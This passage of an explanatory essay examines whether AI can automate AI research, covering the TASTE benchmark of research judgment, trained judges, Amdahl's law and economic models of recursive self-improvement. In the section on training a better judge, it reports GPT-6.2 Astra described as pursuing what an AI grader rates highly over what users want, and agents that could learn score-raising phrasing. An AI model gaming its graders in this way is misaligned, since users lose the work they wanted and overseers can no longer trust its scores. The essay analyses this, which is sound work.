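A larger test, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), measures whether models can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals answering 45 questions. One question asked what research could help people anticipate attacks they hadn't designed tests for. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores.

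The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. To estimate human performance, Baig and colleagues compared these preferences with the scores of researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion. The scores matched the preferences 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched them 60% of the time, and the worst about 41%.

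Since guessing would give 50%, even the best result is weak. With 92 pairs, the standard deviation of a guesser's score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 92) = 0.052

or about five percentage points. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models. If all of them had guessed independently, the best would typically have scored about 60% by luck. Fable 5's result does have some other support, because its score rose from 48% to 60% as it did more reasoning. It also improved, from 46% to 58%, when it had to score each proposal separately.

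Fable 5 did worst on pairs where both proposals answered the same question. It got 69% right on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, so its 60% overall average implies that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right, which is much worse than guessing. On those 18 pairs, models tended to prefer the proposal that answered the question more directly, despite instructions not to focus on that. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 points. This bias looks fixable, and the team thinks future models could close the gap with people.

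Some models' estimates of which of two proposals was better also shifted by as much as 25 percentage points when the order of the proposals was reversed, a weakness that is harder to explain away.

Newer models had not closed the gap by November, when Sarah Wang (2026) reported a rerun in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two other new models scored near chance. A score below chance is odd, because a model with no judgment should get about half the pairs right. Astra's score could be bad luck, or the model could consistently pick proposals that the researchers disliked, as Fable 5 did on the 18 pairs.

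The researchers' preferences are also an imperfect standard. Nobody has carried out the proposed projects, so a model that disagreed with them might sometimes have been right. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

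Before the discussions and the filtering, the researchers agreed only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues attribute 17% of the disagreements to one person misreading the proposal, 23% to different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would work, and 21% to different views on how to weigh qualities such as importance and novelty. More careful reading would resolve the first kind of disagreement but not necessarily the others.

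### Training a better judge

A developer could train a model specifically to judge research, and some evidence suggests that this works. In 2025, *TastyBench* found that leading models were "quite bad" at predicting which papers would gain citations fastest. In 2026, Tong and colleagues trained a model on 700,000 pairs of papers, each with one highly cited paper and one with few citations. According to *Today's Overview* (2026), the model predicted papers' impact better than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, even for later years and for fields not in its training data.

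Tong and colleagues then used this judge as a reward to train a second model to propose research ideas. So researchers have already tried the route Kirgis and colleagues describe, at least for the first stage of a project. But an idea that a judge expects to attract citations may fail when someone tries it. Citations also depend on fashion and the size of a field, and *TastyBench* suggests that they are a flawed measure of good research.

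Expert opinions might be a better training signal, but they take a long time to collect. Judging from the schedule that Baig and colleagues describe, the researchers spent about 90 hours producing the 92 pairs in *TASTE*, or roughly an hour per pair. At that rate, 700,000 pairs would take one person about 350 years of full-time work. A training set could probably use many of the less certain preferences that the benchmark discarded, so collecting one might take much less time.

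Even an accurate judge might become less accurate once a model had been trained to get high scores from it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. A research agent with the same habit could learn which phrases and kinds of experiments raise its scores. The AI reviewers that Iacob and colleagues tested already favored AI-written papers over human ones.

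*TASTE* contains a small example of this problem. When models could see examples of the researchers' earlier preferences, some scores went up, but the models' explanations showed that they often relied on simple shortcuts, such as checking which techniques a researcher liked. Baig and colleagues left the examples out of the main test for this reason, and suggest using the benchmark to check other training methods, not to train models.

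### More reasoning and a rewritten scaffold

Kirgis and colleagues also tried two easier ways to improve the agents. The simpler one was to turn on Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning after the first attempts. The agents then read and wrote better and kept working until closer to the deadline instead of finishing within a few days, but the main failures remained.

The size of the improvement is unknown because the original authors never graded the first papers. Fable 5 did better on *TASTE* with reasoning, which suggests that even more reasoning might help, although several other models showed no gain.

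Having Fable 5 rewrite the scaffold did little to help. Kirgis and colleagues point out that Fable 5 made some of the same mistakes as the research agents, such as putting too much weight on a single run.

AIDE2 did better at this kind of job, but it could test each change on benchmarks. Fable 5 had no score that measured whether a new rule led to better research. To produce one, the team would have had to run the new scaffold for several days on several questions and then find a reliable judge for the papers. So a lack of reliable judges slows improvements to scaffolds as well as to models.

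### How quickly is judgment improving?

The answer depends on which kind of judgment researchers measure. Sherburn studied how well leading models choose experiments for a fixed problem, and found that their compute multiplier doubled about every 14 months from 2023 to December 2025, and about every three months after that. The 95% confidence interval for the recent doubling time is 1.7 to 5.0 months, so even the slowest rate in that range is much faster than the earlier one. The time horizons that METR measures have also grown quickly.

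Models have not shown a comparable trend in judging proposals. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on *TASTE* despite being among the best models on general tests of agents, and the November models did no better. This fits the argument that models improve faster at skills with a clear score. However, *TASTE* is small enough that it could miss a modest improvement, and it is weak evidence of how models would do if a company seriously tried to train them in research judgment.

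When announcing the study on X, Narayanan said he was "very open" to the idea that the limits on judgment and creativity could shift quickly, but doubted that RSI could arrive "simply by hill climbing at scale".

These views are compatible, but a good judge would make them harder to tell apart. If developers had a judge that experts trusted and that stayed accurate while models trained against it, learning to do open-ended research would be a form of hill-climbing. Someone who expects such a judge soon has reason to expect the agents' research to improve quickly too. The AI reviewers in the shadow evaluations and the models in *TASTE* were not yet good enough to justify that expectation, but neither had special training as judges.

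## Would automating only the measurable parts of research be enough?

If nobody builds such a judge, RSI would have to come from work that agents can already score, such as making training faster or cheaper. Whether that would be enough depends on whether open-ended research lies on the *critical path*, the sequence of steps that determines how long a project takes. Speeding up a step off this path doesn't finish the project sooner, and doing that step slowly may not delay the project.

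Kirgis and colleagues concede that the skills they tested may not be needed for recursive self-improvement (RSI). They don't know how much of the work at leading AI companies is open-ended and how much is hill-climbing, or improving a measurable score. The AI as Normal Technology post therefore goes beyond what the shadow evaluations tested when it argues that hill-climbing will bring efficiency gains but not broad RSI.

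Even if agents became good researchers, progress could still run into the other bottlenecks the post lists, such as limited computing power and the need for real-world data. Nobody foresaw one of these bottlenecks, the supply of good reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated tasks that models practice on. Their importance became clear only when they turned out to help models benefit from more computation per answer.

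AI has already helped with that bottleneck. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report in *When AI Builds AI* that, at a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an employee of a leading AI company described using internal AI tools to make about a thousand of these environments, far more than one person could have built.

### Amdahl's law

The post relies on Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to work out how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster. If a share *p* of the work speeds up by a factor *s*, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole speeds up by

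S = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose a project takes 100 days, and agents can do 90 days' worth of the work a hundred times faster. That part now takes 0.9 days, but the other ten days of work remain. The whole project therefore takes 10.9 days, which is about nine times as fast.

| Share of the work that speeds up (*p*) | Overall speedup if that part is 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
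|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

According to the post, with many stubborn bottlenecks, even a hundredfold speedup of the automated parts would produce only "a small speedup" overall. That fairly describes the first row but not the last. Benchmarks that time agents against people mostly give information about *s*, and when *p* is 50%, raising *s* from 10 to 100 makes almost no difference to the overall speedup. The disagreement is mainly about *p*, which nobody has measured well.

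*p* is a share of time, not of tasks or lines of code. If engineers spent a third of their time writing code, an agent that wrote all of it instantly would make them only 1.5 times as fast.

### What the formula leaves out

Amdahl's law assumes that people do the same work as before, but they often do more of a task when it becomes easier. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* presents this as an example of work that would not otherwise have happened, and reports the engineer in charge's estimate that a person would have needed four years. In research, a team that can easily run experiments with agents could test ten ideas instead of thinking hard about which one to test.

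This would partly replace judgment with experiments, but experiments need chips. By one estimate, about 90% of the computing power that OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. If the chips are already busy, testing ten ideas means postponing something else. Judgment about which experiments to run would then limit progress again, because it determines how much a company learns from its chips.

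The share *p* can also change. Toner and colleagues describe an "explosion" model in which AI takes over more and more of the research and each improvement helps remove the remaining bottlenecks. If *p* rose from 50% to 99%, the same hundredfold speedup would make research 50 times as fast instead of twice as fast. In their "fizzle" model, automation spreads the same way, but further improvements become so hard to find that AI's capabilities level off.

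They contrast these with a model based on Amdahl's law, in which tasks that are hard to automate limit the overall pace, and with an "expanding pie" model, in which progress keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do. Under the expanding pie model, research might become very fast, but people would remain central to it. Toner and colleagues adapted their diagrams of these two models from a LinkedIn post that Kapoor wrote in September 2025.

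### Could narrow skills sustain the loop?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which first appeared in July and was revised in September, covers this in more detail. It avoids using "RSI" as a technical term because people define it so differently. Instead, it asks when AI progress would produce a *self-sustaining acceleration*, meaning that progress would keep speeding up without any growth in human labor or computing power.

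In their basic model, better algorithms produce more capable AI from the same amount of computing power, and more capable AI finds better algorithms faster. They describe the strength of each link as an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. Algorithmic progress accelerates by itself if

*a* + (*b* × *c*) > 1

Here *a* is the direct effect of existing algorithms on the rate of new discoveries, *b* is the effect of AI's capabilities on that rate, and *c* is the effect of better algorithms on those capabilities. The value of *a* is usually below 1 because ideas get harder to find. The threshold is 1 because the rate of discovery has to grow at least as fast as the stock of algorithms for the stock's percentage growth rate to hold steady.

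With invented values of 0.4 for *a*, 0.5 for *b* and 0.8 for *c*, the sum is 0.8 and progress slows over time. If AI became more useful in research and *b* rose to 0.9, the sum would be 1.12 and progress would accelerate, even if AI did not do all of the research.

Only capabilities that help improve algorithms matter in this formula. Cunningham and colleagues call these narrow capabilities, and call those that affect the wider economy broad. AI could therefore get better at AI research at an accelerating rate while remaining mediocre at running a business or developing drugs. Cunningham and colleagues think narrow capabilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term.

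This contradicts the August post less directly than it seems to, because the two use "narrow" differently. Narayanan and Kapoor call a task narrow if a program can check whether it succeeded. Cunningham and colleagues count any capability that improves algorithms as narrow, and choosing hypotheses could well be one. Their simplest model therefore doesn't show that automating only checkable tasks would be enough.

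Another model by Cunningham and colleagues is closer to the post's argument. Suppose that training a model requires two processes that each use half of the computing power, and that AI can improve only one of them. Making that process a hundred times more efficient would reduce the total computing power needed by about half, as Amdahl's law predicts. Progress might accelerate at first and then stall, which they call a "growth spurt". Some improvements also have a low limit. A GPU program that already runs at 50% of maximum efficiency can only double in speed.

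They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in reducing the cost of running a model, and less with designing new architectures. This gives a reason why hill-climbing would produce efficiency gains and then run out, as the post believes. But a growth spurt would continue if AI began to speed up the design of new architectures too. An agent trying only to raise a score might also stumble on something much more widely useful, such as a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.

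### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues also make a rough estimate with real data. They measure capabilities in points on Epoch's index of many benchmarks and estimate that a model gains about 6.5 points whenever algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient. They also assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, so that extra effort has paid off in proportion. The acceleration then sustains itself if each additional point makes research more productive by at least

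1 / 6.5 = 0.15

or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than Opus 4.7, so it would have had to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive than its predecessor did.

For comparison, Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI in engineering. A year later, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, this comes to

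ln(4) / 16 = 0.087

or about 9% per point. To reach the threshold, the staff would have had to become nearly 12 times as productive.

This is somewhat reassuring, especially since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. But an average over 16 points can hide a recent increase, and Cunningham and colleagues think the benefit per point has been growing. They note that the share of OpenAI's research compute used by internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in the six months to July 2026. The estimate also combines staff reports about Claude Mythos Preview with the index score of a different model.

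In a note for METR (2026), two of the coauthors call the calibration "very loose". They consider the effect of AI's capabilities on algorithmic progress the most uncertain link. They do not find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

One of those possible bottlenecks is computing power for training. Research cited by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that algorithmic progress has been faster for large models (about 2.5 times a year) than for small ones (1.5 times). If new algorithms help mainly at larger scale, even fully automated research would have to wait for companies to install more chips.

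### What the laboratories report

Anthropic's evidence is mostly about activity. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity, not quality. The fourfold figure in the calibration comes from a March poll of 130 employees on its research teams, and the company expects the true gain was somewhat lower.

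An outside estimate is much lower still. *My picture of the present in AI*, which predates the announcement of Mythos Preview, puts the speedup of research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.4 times at the start of 2026 and 1.6 times a few months later.

These figures give a sense of how uncertain *p* is. Solving Amdahl's law for *p* gives

*p* = (1 − 1/S) / (1 − 1/*s*)

If coding had become eight times as fast, an overall speedup of 1.6 would imply that *p* is 43%, while a speedup of 4 would imply 86%. Speeding up the same tasks a hundredfold would then produce an overall speedup of 1.7 with the lower share and 6.6 with the higher. Neither share is a serious estimate, because lines of code are a poor measure of speed and the studies cover different groups of people. But the shares are far enough apart that the overall change could be modest or dramatic.

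Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding sessions at Anthropic reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model judges these sessions, counting one as successful if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. In one such task, a routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting after another and found the cause in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that this would normally have taken two or three days.

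The task was open-ended in that nobody had told Claude where to look, but the engineers could tell when the crashes stopped. The result is good evidence that agents can handle vague engineering problems, but weak evidence that they can decide what a research project should study.

Another of Anthropic's tests is more relevant to judgment. Anthropic asked different models what they would have done next at 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unproductive detour. A Claude model that could see how the session ended then compared their answers with the researcher's choice. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's answer better 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

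Anthropic had picked moments when the person chose badly. In 127 other moments when the person's choice was strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time. Models might therefore save researchers from some mistakes while still choosing worse than a researcher who is on the right track. The improvement between models suggests this weakness is shrinking.

In October, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) that Google DeepMind had found no significant speedup in its AI's improvement, even though AI wrote most of the company's production code. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and investment.

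This measure comes closest to the overall speedup that matters, but it has no comparison group. If ideas were getting harder to find, progress might have slowed without AI's help, so a steady trend could hide a real contribution from AI. In late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

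The two statements may be compatible. Cunningham and a coauthor point out in the METR note that some people use "RSI" for any feedback from AI to its own development, while others use it only for feedback strong enough to cause runaway growth. Kavukcuoglu meant AI helping to build its successors, which can happen without any acceleration.

A faster rise in benchmark scores doesn't prove that AI is speeding up research, because it can also have other causes. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

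In December, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years (Kaplan, 2026). Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, and public estimates of that number have typically been too high. The large role of algorithmic progress makes the feedback loop more plausible, because automated research would produce better algorithms. If most gains had come from larger training runs, faster research would have mattered less.

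But Kaplan doesn't say how much of the algorithmic progress came from AI or from hill-climbing. Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so better algorithms don't remove the need for chips. The essay includes Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Agents could speed up the later reinforcement-learning stage, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems, without affecting pretraining loss.

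### Measuring the automated share

A direct estimate of *p* would start from a list of what AI researchers do. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes one, modeled on O\*NET, a database that economists use to study the tasks in about 1,000 American jobs. The O\*NET entry closest to an AI researcher includes tasks as vague as analyzing problems to develop computer solutions. Epoch instead lists more than sixty specific tasks in six categories. One category covers operational work, such as watching a training run for problems and keeping a large cluster of chips working.

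The Epoch team rated each task from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. A 2 means AI speeds up parts of the task while a person directs most of the work, and a 4 means AI completes most of the task from a general request. The team calls the ratings subjective and invites corrections. It split tasks whose parts might be automated at very different times, and went into more detail where the work requires taste, such as deciding whether to try a training method on a larger scale.

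Counting the automated tasks would not give *p*, however. If AI could do 54 of 60 tasks, but the other six had taken up half of the researchers' time, *p* would be 50%, not 90%. An estimate would also need a record of how long each task takes and which tasks hold up the others. Epoch adds that AI might not need to do some tasks, such as writing memos for colleagues, and might make progress in ways that look nothing like human research.

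Toner and colleagues suggest watching what companies do. A company that stopped hiring junior engineers but kept hiring research scientists would probably expect to automate engineering first. They also propose tracking how much companies spend on agents compared with staff, and the fraction of improvements for which AI would deserve to be first author. The last measure would be especially useful because it would show whether AI was contributing to the advances themselves or only to the work around them.

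Toner and colleagues rank research skills in four levels, from engineering through experiments and ideas to strategy. In January 2026 they knew of no benchmarks for ideas or strategy, although *TASTE* and *TasteVal* have since tested parts of the ideas level. Full automation requires strategy, and they warn that evidence about that level may not appear until shortly before AI reaches it.

Even good data might not end the disagreement. People who expect fast progress can blame each weakness on software tools that developers will soon fix, while people who expect slow progress can reply that the tasks AI has mastered were the easy ones to specify and check. Both explanations have been right about some past weaknesses, so neither is unreasonable.

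Companies also hold most of the relevant data. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its computing power. It includes a first set of figures, and Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access to check such figures.

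METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) illustrates the limits of outside access. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore can't check how well the evidence supports the conclusions.

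Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheap method that would reveal fewer secrets. Companies could ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice the computing power for experiments, or both. If twice as many researchers would barely help, automating their work wouldn't help much either until the company had more chips.

### The case for fast automation

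Anthropic gives the fullest argument that automating measurable work could be enough. Like Clark, who cowrote its essay, the company thinks AI advances mostly through incremental work and only rarely through big new ideas. It argues that even if Claude never acquires good research taste, people could set research directions, which is a "single-digit fraction" of the work, and leave the rest to Claude.

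If that fraction is right, *p* is between 91% and 99%, and a hundredfold speedup of the rest would make research 10 to 50 times as fast. At 20 times the current pace, five years of progress would take three months. But the essay includes no measurement of how much time setting directions takes. If it takes 30%, research could become at most 3.3 times as fast, however much the rest speeds up.

Anthropic also describes the result as "compounding acceleration", which doesn't follow from a fixed division of labor. If people always have to do 5% of the original work at the original speed, research can't become more than 20 times as fast, however good the agents get. For the acceleration to compound, the human share has to keep shrinking, so AI would eventually have to take over some of the judgment too. Anthropic thinks this may happen, because research taste could be another skill that models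 lack at first and then learn, as they did with explaining jokes.

Anthropic's engineers now produce code faster than people can review it, and its staff have more ideas than they can pursue. The company cites Amdahl's law to explain the review bottleneck. An automated reviewer already reads every proposed change, and a retrospective test suggested that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chatbot site. The review bottleneck may therefore shrink, but a reviewer that misses about two-thirds of such bugs can't yet replace people.

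Narayanan and Kapoor's more recent position depends less on how this turns out. In their November essay, Kapoor and colleagues take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, without assuming that this leads to superintelligence. They still see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. But their argument relies mainly on bottlenecks outside the laboratory, and they criticize the view that superintelligence would simply remove them.

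This position could be correct even if the opinion in the August post is wrong and hill-climbing does produce a self-sustaining acceleration in narrow capabilities, because AI might still need data from each new field before it became useful there.
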